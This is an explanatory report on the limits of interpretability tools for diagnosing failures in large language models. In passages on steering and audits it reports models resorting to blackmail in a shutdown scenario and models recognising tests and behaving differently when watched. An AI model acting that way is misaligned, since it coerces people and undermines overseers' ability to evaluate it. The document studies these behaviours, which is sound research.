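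Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "real" and "simulated" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead every reader. Starting from ordinary summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but a high score can't exclude it. Denamganaï also cites an experiment with an NLA that started out making implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

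To measure how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, Denamganaï gave monitors several accounts of a conversation and asked them to pick the true one. If $s$ is a monitor's score and $s_0$ is its score with the evidence shuffled between conversations, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

For example, a monitor that scores 0.56 with the right evidence and 0.50 with shuffled evidence has a gain of 0.06/0.50, or 12%. With an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, monitors gained 58–74% when they only had to tell which conversation an account described. When the false accounts were about the same conversation and differed from the true one in one or two details, a language model reading the NLA's descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

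A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is most useful where reading the text is not enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions revealed hidden knowledge. The descriptions also sometimes showed that Qwen had invented a record, with phrases such as "mock license records", but these results varied widely between training runs.

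NLAs did much worse at explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Both studies gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether the hint had changed the answer. In Denamganaï's test, the descriptions never mentioned the hint, although a linear probe could be used to detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor a better design helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe result suggests that activations can contain this information even when the descriptions omit it, at least in the models and task tested there.

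More training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. An NLA can reconstruct an activation well by repeating the text that produced it, which gives an investigator no new information. In another experiment, a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during the last 50 training steps, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague.

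The signal that Mythos 5's environment was real is a single claim, and an account calling the environment simulated would differ by one word. NLAs for the small models were poor at distinguishing such accounts, so the 44 cases are a reason to investigate further, not evidence of what Mythos 5 believed. The NLAs for Claude may be more reliable, but that needs testing on the same kind of task.

Researchers could also test the signal by changing "real" to "simulated" in a description and steering Mythos 5 along the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the mouse. If the model's actions changed, that would show that the signal has some influence on them, but not that it is a belief. Šekrst and Geld's objection to similar experiments would still apply, because the model might respond to the added direction as it would to a sentence in its prompt.

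## What limits the method in large models

Anthropic could not establish what Mythos 5 believed, although it had full access to the model and had built the tools itself. Some of the difficulty was specific to that inquiry, but much of it would arise in tracing almost any failure in a large model. The tools researchers use to find a cause miss part of what the model represents, and the interventions they use to confirm that cause can also give misleading results.

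### What autoencoders leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. But variance measures a signal's size, not its importance. If a signal for "this is a test" makes up 1% of the variance, an autoencoder that explains 90% could miss it completely, while one that explains only 65% could capture it perfectly.

A more practical measure is how well the model performs when it runs on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of 16 million latents to rebuild GPT-4's activations, and GPT-4 running on them predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

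Rare concepts are one reason dictionaries have to be so large. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of about a billion latents. This makes diagnosis harder, because a fault that testing missed may well have a rare cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists both the reconstruction errors and the expense of large dictionaries as unsolved problems.

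The contents of a dictionary also depend partly on chance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different latents. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared across seeds.

The training objective from the introduction shows one way this can happen. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 and a strength of 4, so its penalty is 4λ. Two latents with that same direction and a strength of 2 each would rebuild the activation equally well, and their total penalty would also be 4λ. The objective therefore doesn't determine whether a concept gets one latent or two. If it gets two and a researcher ablates only one, half of the concept remains.

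### Comparisons with simpler tools

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. Ordinary probes on the model's activations did better than classifiers built on autoencoder latents. Training the autoencoders on chat text closed about half the gap. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

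A probe is well suited to detecting harmful intent, because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples. Autoencoders are mainly useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the stock phrase in Tulu 3 or the "provocative" latent that linked two unrelated faults. The comparison doesn't test that use, but it shows that a developer who already suspects a particular cause should start with a probe.

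Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for steering in *AxBench*, which compares methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. Asking the model for the concept worked best for steering. The best way to detect a concept was to use the difference between average activations with and without it. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) cites this result alongside another study in which vectors made from instructions had less effect than the instructions themselves.

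The best reply is that the latents were poorly chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that produce it in the output. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective and brought autoencoders close to methods that use labels.

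### Latents that look alike but act differently

Researchers usually decide what a latent represents from the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, but this evidence can reveal little about the latent's effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents, active on the same word, that both appeared to represent green. Suppressing the first changed nothing, but suppressing the second changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

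The difference became clear when the researchers looked at which later features each one influenced. They ranked these by the strength of the connection, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. The first feature influenced others for colour codes used in programming. The second influenced features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore asked the model for the code for green. This time, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

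To see whether such connections help in general, they made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers scored it by

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

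A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranks about second on average. The usual descriptions are barely more accurate than guessing, but they would do better on an ordinary selection of features, because the researchers deliberately chose features with similar descriptions.

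Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a test in which an assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on that desperation. Strengthening this feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

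### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

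Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), repeated the demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for patterns in the activations that matched whether a review was positive. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, some patterns appeared statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30 of 600 meaningless comparisons would pass by chance.

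A correction for multiple tests solves that problem, but it doesn't explain why a probe also did better than chance on the random network. One likely reason is that every word still has its own random vector, so sentences with "dreadful" and sentences with "wonderful" produce different activations. The probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network hasn't learned what the words mean. The paper cites similar false findings from autoencoders and circuit-finding methods. Some saliency maps also stay much the same when a network's weights are replaced.

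The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on altered versions of the network. If $B$ random networks serve as the comparison, the probability of a result at least this strong by luck is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe scores 0.84 on the trained network, and 20 random networks average 0.72 with none reaching 0.84. Then $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The result is significant, but training accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.34 by which the probe beats guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

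A researcher can run control comparisons even on a large model by scrambling a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random or shuffling the labels. None of these requires retraining the model, and each needs at most one extra run.

But passing the test is only weak evidence that a latent caused a failure. The "keys" latent from the introduction didn't cause the failures, yet it would probably pass, because a random network is unlikely to represent cryptography.

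### When several explanations fit equally well

Even a real effect may have more than one explanation. To define the problem, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation $e$ as a simple model that predicts how the network would respond to various tests $q$, such as removing a component. Its error is the average distance $D$ between what the network does and what the explanation predicts:

$$L(e) = \underset{q}{\text{mean}}\; D\big(\text{network}(q),\, e(q)\big)$$

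An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. The paper argues that in most common kinds of interpretability research, several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error.

A common way to test an explanation of a model's answer is to remove every component the explanation leaves out and check whether the model still gives the right answer. If components A and B can each produce that answer alone, then "A produces the answer" and "B produces the answer" both pass. Each names a single component, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help choose between them.

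Removing A and B one at a time distinguishes the explanations. The first predicts that the answer will disappear when the researcher removes only A, and the second predicts that it will disappear when the researcher removes only B. The answer remains in both cases, so only the explanation that either one is enough fits every result. More varied interventions are therefore the main remedy when a network has several sufficient causes. For probes, the paper recommends limiting their complexity, because a flexible probe can fit the same data in many ways.

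The problem also occurs in real models. Wang and Veitch found that editing any one of five attention heads was enough to make a model more truthful.

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that the evidence would still have to rule out other algorithms. A developer may not need a unique explanation if switching off a component reliably stops a fault and does no other harm, even if other components would have served as well. Uniqueness matters more when the question is what a model was doing, as it was with Mythos 5, because incompatible explanations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

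### Controls that change behaviour too

A steering experiment should include a control, usually a random direction of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), for example, steered Gemma-2-9B with a direction for explaining things by analogy. This raised the model's overall score from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random directions left it unchanged. Subtracting the direction made the model use analogies less.

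Random directions are a weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically extends only about 10/√4096, or 0.16, along any given direction, so it may have little effect on any concept the model uses. A vector made from two real sentences is more likely to point in a direction that the later layers respond to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried controls of this second kind. Anthropic had steered its own models to suppress their representation of being tested, to see whether they would behave worse. In April 2026, Bloom's team at AISI published a replication, *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, which used GLM-5 and a blackmail scenario. The intended vector was the difference between activations for texts about being tested and texts about being in real use. One control vector came from two sentences about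 putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, the book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the intended one. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model said it was being tested and didn't blackmail anyone. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect.

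The intended vector may still have suppressed the representation of a test, but a change in behaviour isn't enough to show that it did. Smith reports that the AISI researchers still think the models in Anthropic's experiments probably behaved differently because they recognised a test. The AISI researchers steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and a gentler intervention might have been more specific.

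One solution is to test many unrelated vectors instead of one or two, and apply the same formula as for random networks. If 30 of 100 unrelated vectors increased blackmail at least as much as the intended one, $p$ would be 31/101, or 0.31, and the researchers would have no evidence of a specific effect.

Researchers can also choose a control that tests the most likely alternative explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added the vector for a concept to Claude Opus 4.1's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The added vector could have simply made the model more likely to say "yes", so they also added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say "yes" to these questions more often.

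Steering towards a competing target is an even stricter test. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* scored every answer for its use of both frameworks, so a vector that encouraged moral reasoning in general would not be mistaken for one that favoured a particular framework. The vectors did not separate the two frameworks.

The vector can also represent the wrong thing. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The models' errors were mostly contradictions that they labelled "entailment". On those items, the correct answer was always "contradiction" and the wrong answer always "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures was almost the same as the difference between the two labels. Steering with such a vector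 can correct the errors simply by making the model favour "contradiction", which causes new errors on cases it used to get right. With one version of the vector, accuracy on real entailments fell to 44.2%.

The researchers suggest balancing the labels among the successes and failures before computing the vector. A developer should also measure how steering affects cases the model already handled correctly.

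### Backup components

Ablation can understate a component's importance when another component takes over. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that mainly copied the right name to the output in the "John and Mary" task from the introduction. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then began to do the same job.

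McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers and named it the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might encourage backups because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer and head B adds nothing, but B adds 1.5 when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 0.5, a quarter of what A added in the original run. If the researcher also holds B's contribution at its original value of zero, the score falls by 2.0. This second test measures what A contributed, while ordinary ablation measures how much the model depends on having A.

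The first figure is better for explaining a failure that has already happened, and the second is better for predicting what a repair would do. If a developer permanently ablates a harmful component, its backup may cause the same fault.

Researchers can find backups by removing components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand components have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Patching often takes fewer tests. If a researcher corrupts the prompt so that neither a head nor its backup works, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, which reveals both without testing them as a pair. Patching can't distinguish the head that contributed to the original answer from the one that could have, so researchers still need to check which was active in the original run.

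### Cost and access

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 20 million gigabytes. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations. A fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²², which would take about 175,000 hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the computing alone would cost $210,000 to $350,000. Gemma 2's largest version has 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

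Reading the results also takes a long time. A person who spent one minute on each of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 283 years, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Attribution makes the work manageable by reducing the list to a few dozen latents, as in the occupation classifier, and language models can label the rest. But their labels are imperfect, and the two green features show that even an accurate label can be a poor guide to what a latent does.

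Researchers can't use the method without the model's weights, however much funding they have. AISI could test Anthropic's steering method only because GLM-5's weights were available, and AISI's result doesn't show whether the same vectors would give misleading results in Claude. When AISI researchers investigated Mythos 5, they relied on its behaviour, written reasoning and answers. An outside expert without the weights can check the logic of a developer's internal analysis, but can't run a control experiment that the developer left out.

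### Practical problems or full understanding

These difficulties have led the two best-known industry teams to change their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real problem. It also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and to design something more complicated only if these fail.

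Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already become pessimistic about the original goal. Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", because Nanda saw no path to reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented case studies that had influenced him.

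Critics object that this approach rewards the wrong work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that almost nobody can explain in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs don't have. If researchers judge both by the same practical results, the work that survives will be whatever raised a score, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding.

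In his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who worked on *AxBench*, rejects the premise that interpretability has had few practical results. His examples include Zeiler and Fergus's use of an attribution method to design a better image classifier in 2013. Another is the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which later helped researchers improve a different kind of language model. Both are improvements in capability, so they show that studying a model's internals can be useful, but not that it is a good way to repair a particular fault.

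The commenter's argument applies more to basic research than to diagnosis. Someone investigating a fault wants a specific result, and a method that does worse than rewording the prompt isn't worth using for that purpose. But practical tests also need controls. Méloux and colleagues point out that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if nobody compares the result with a random network.

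Anthropic has also moved towards practical uses, but it still relies mainly on its own tools. Its interpretability team's priorities from December 2026 emphasise root-cause investigations and monitoring. It already uses natural language autoencoders to check models before release. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the autoencoders revealed cases in the audit of Opus 4.6 where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. These tools can also produce false claims, so investigators need to corroborate the findings with other methods.

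### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and disputes the view, which he helped establish, that single neurons are too tangled to study. If he is right, researchers may not need autoencoders to untangle the neurons.

Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and attributed this to superposition. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that have since become standard, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated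 ones.

Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known example of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

In language models, he thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job that then expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project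 he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

If this holds up, it removes several of the problems above. Neurons are the network's own parts, so they leave no reconstruction error, don't depend on the random seed of a second network and need no extra training. They wouldn't solve the problem of backup components, and a neuron with a clear meaning may still have no effect on the answer being studied.

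The estimates are also preliminary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job. Most poles can also have a single job by this measure even when the representation is superposed. In the example from the introduction, two neurons represented three unrelated features, A, B and C, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The positive pole of the first neuron responds only to A. The positive pole of the second responds only to B, and its negative pole only to C. Three of the four poles therefore have a single job, although the representation is superposed by design.

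The remaining pole responds to both B and C, which are unrelated. Cammarata's stronger evidence is therefore that when a neuron has two functions, they are usually related, which superposition gives no reason to expect. But people can find a connection between almost any two concepts after seeing them together, so judging whether functions are related needs a control, such as asking people to rate pairs of functions taken from different neurons.

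The occupation classifier is a more practical test. In Pythia-70M, ablating latents reduced its gender bias far more than ablating neurons did, but that model is tiny and several years old. Repeating the comparison in a model like Qwen3-32B would show whether its neurons, which are easier to interpret, are also better targets for repair.
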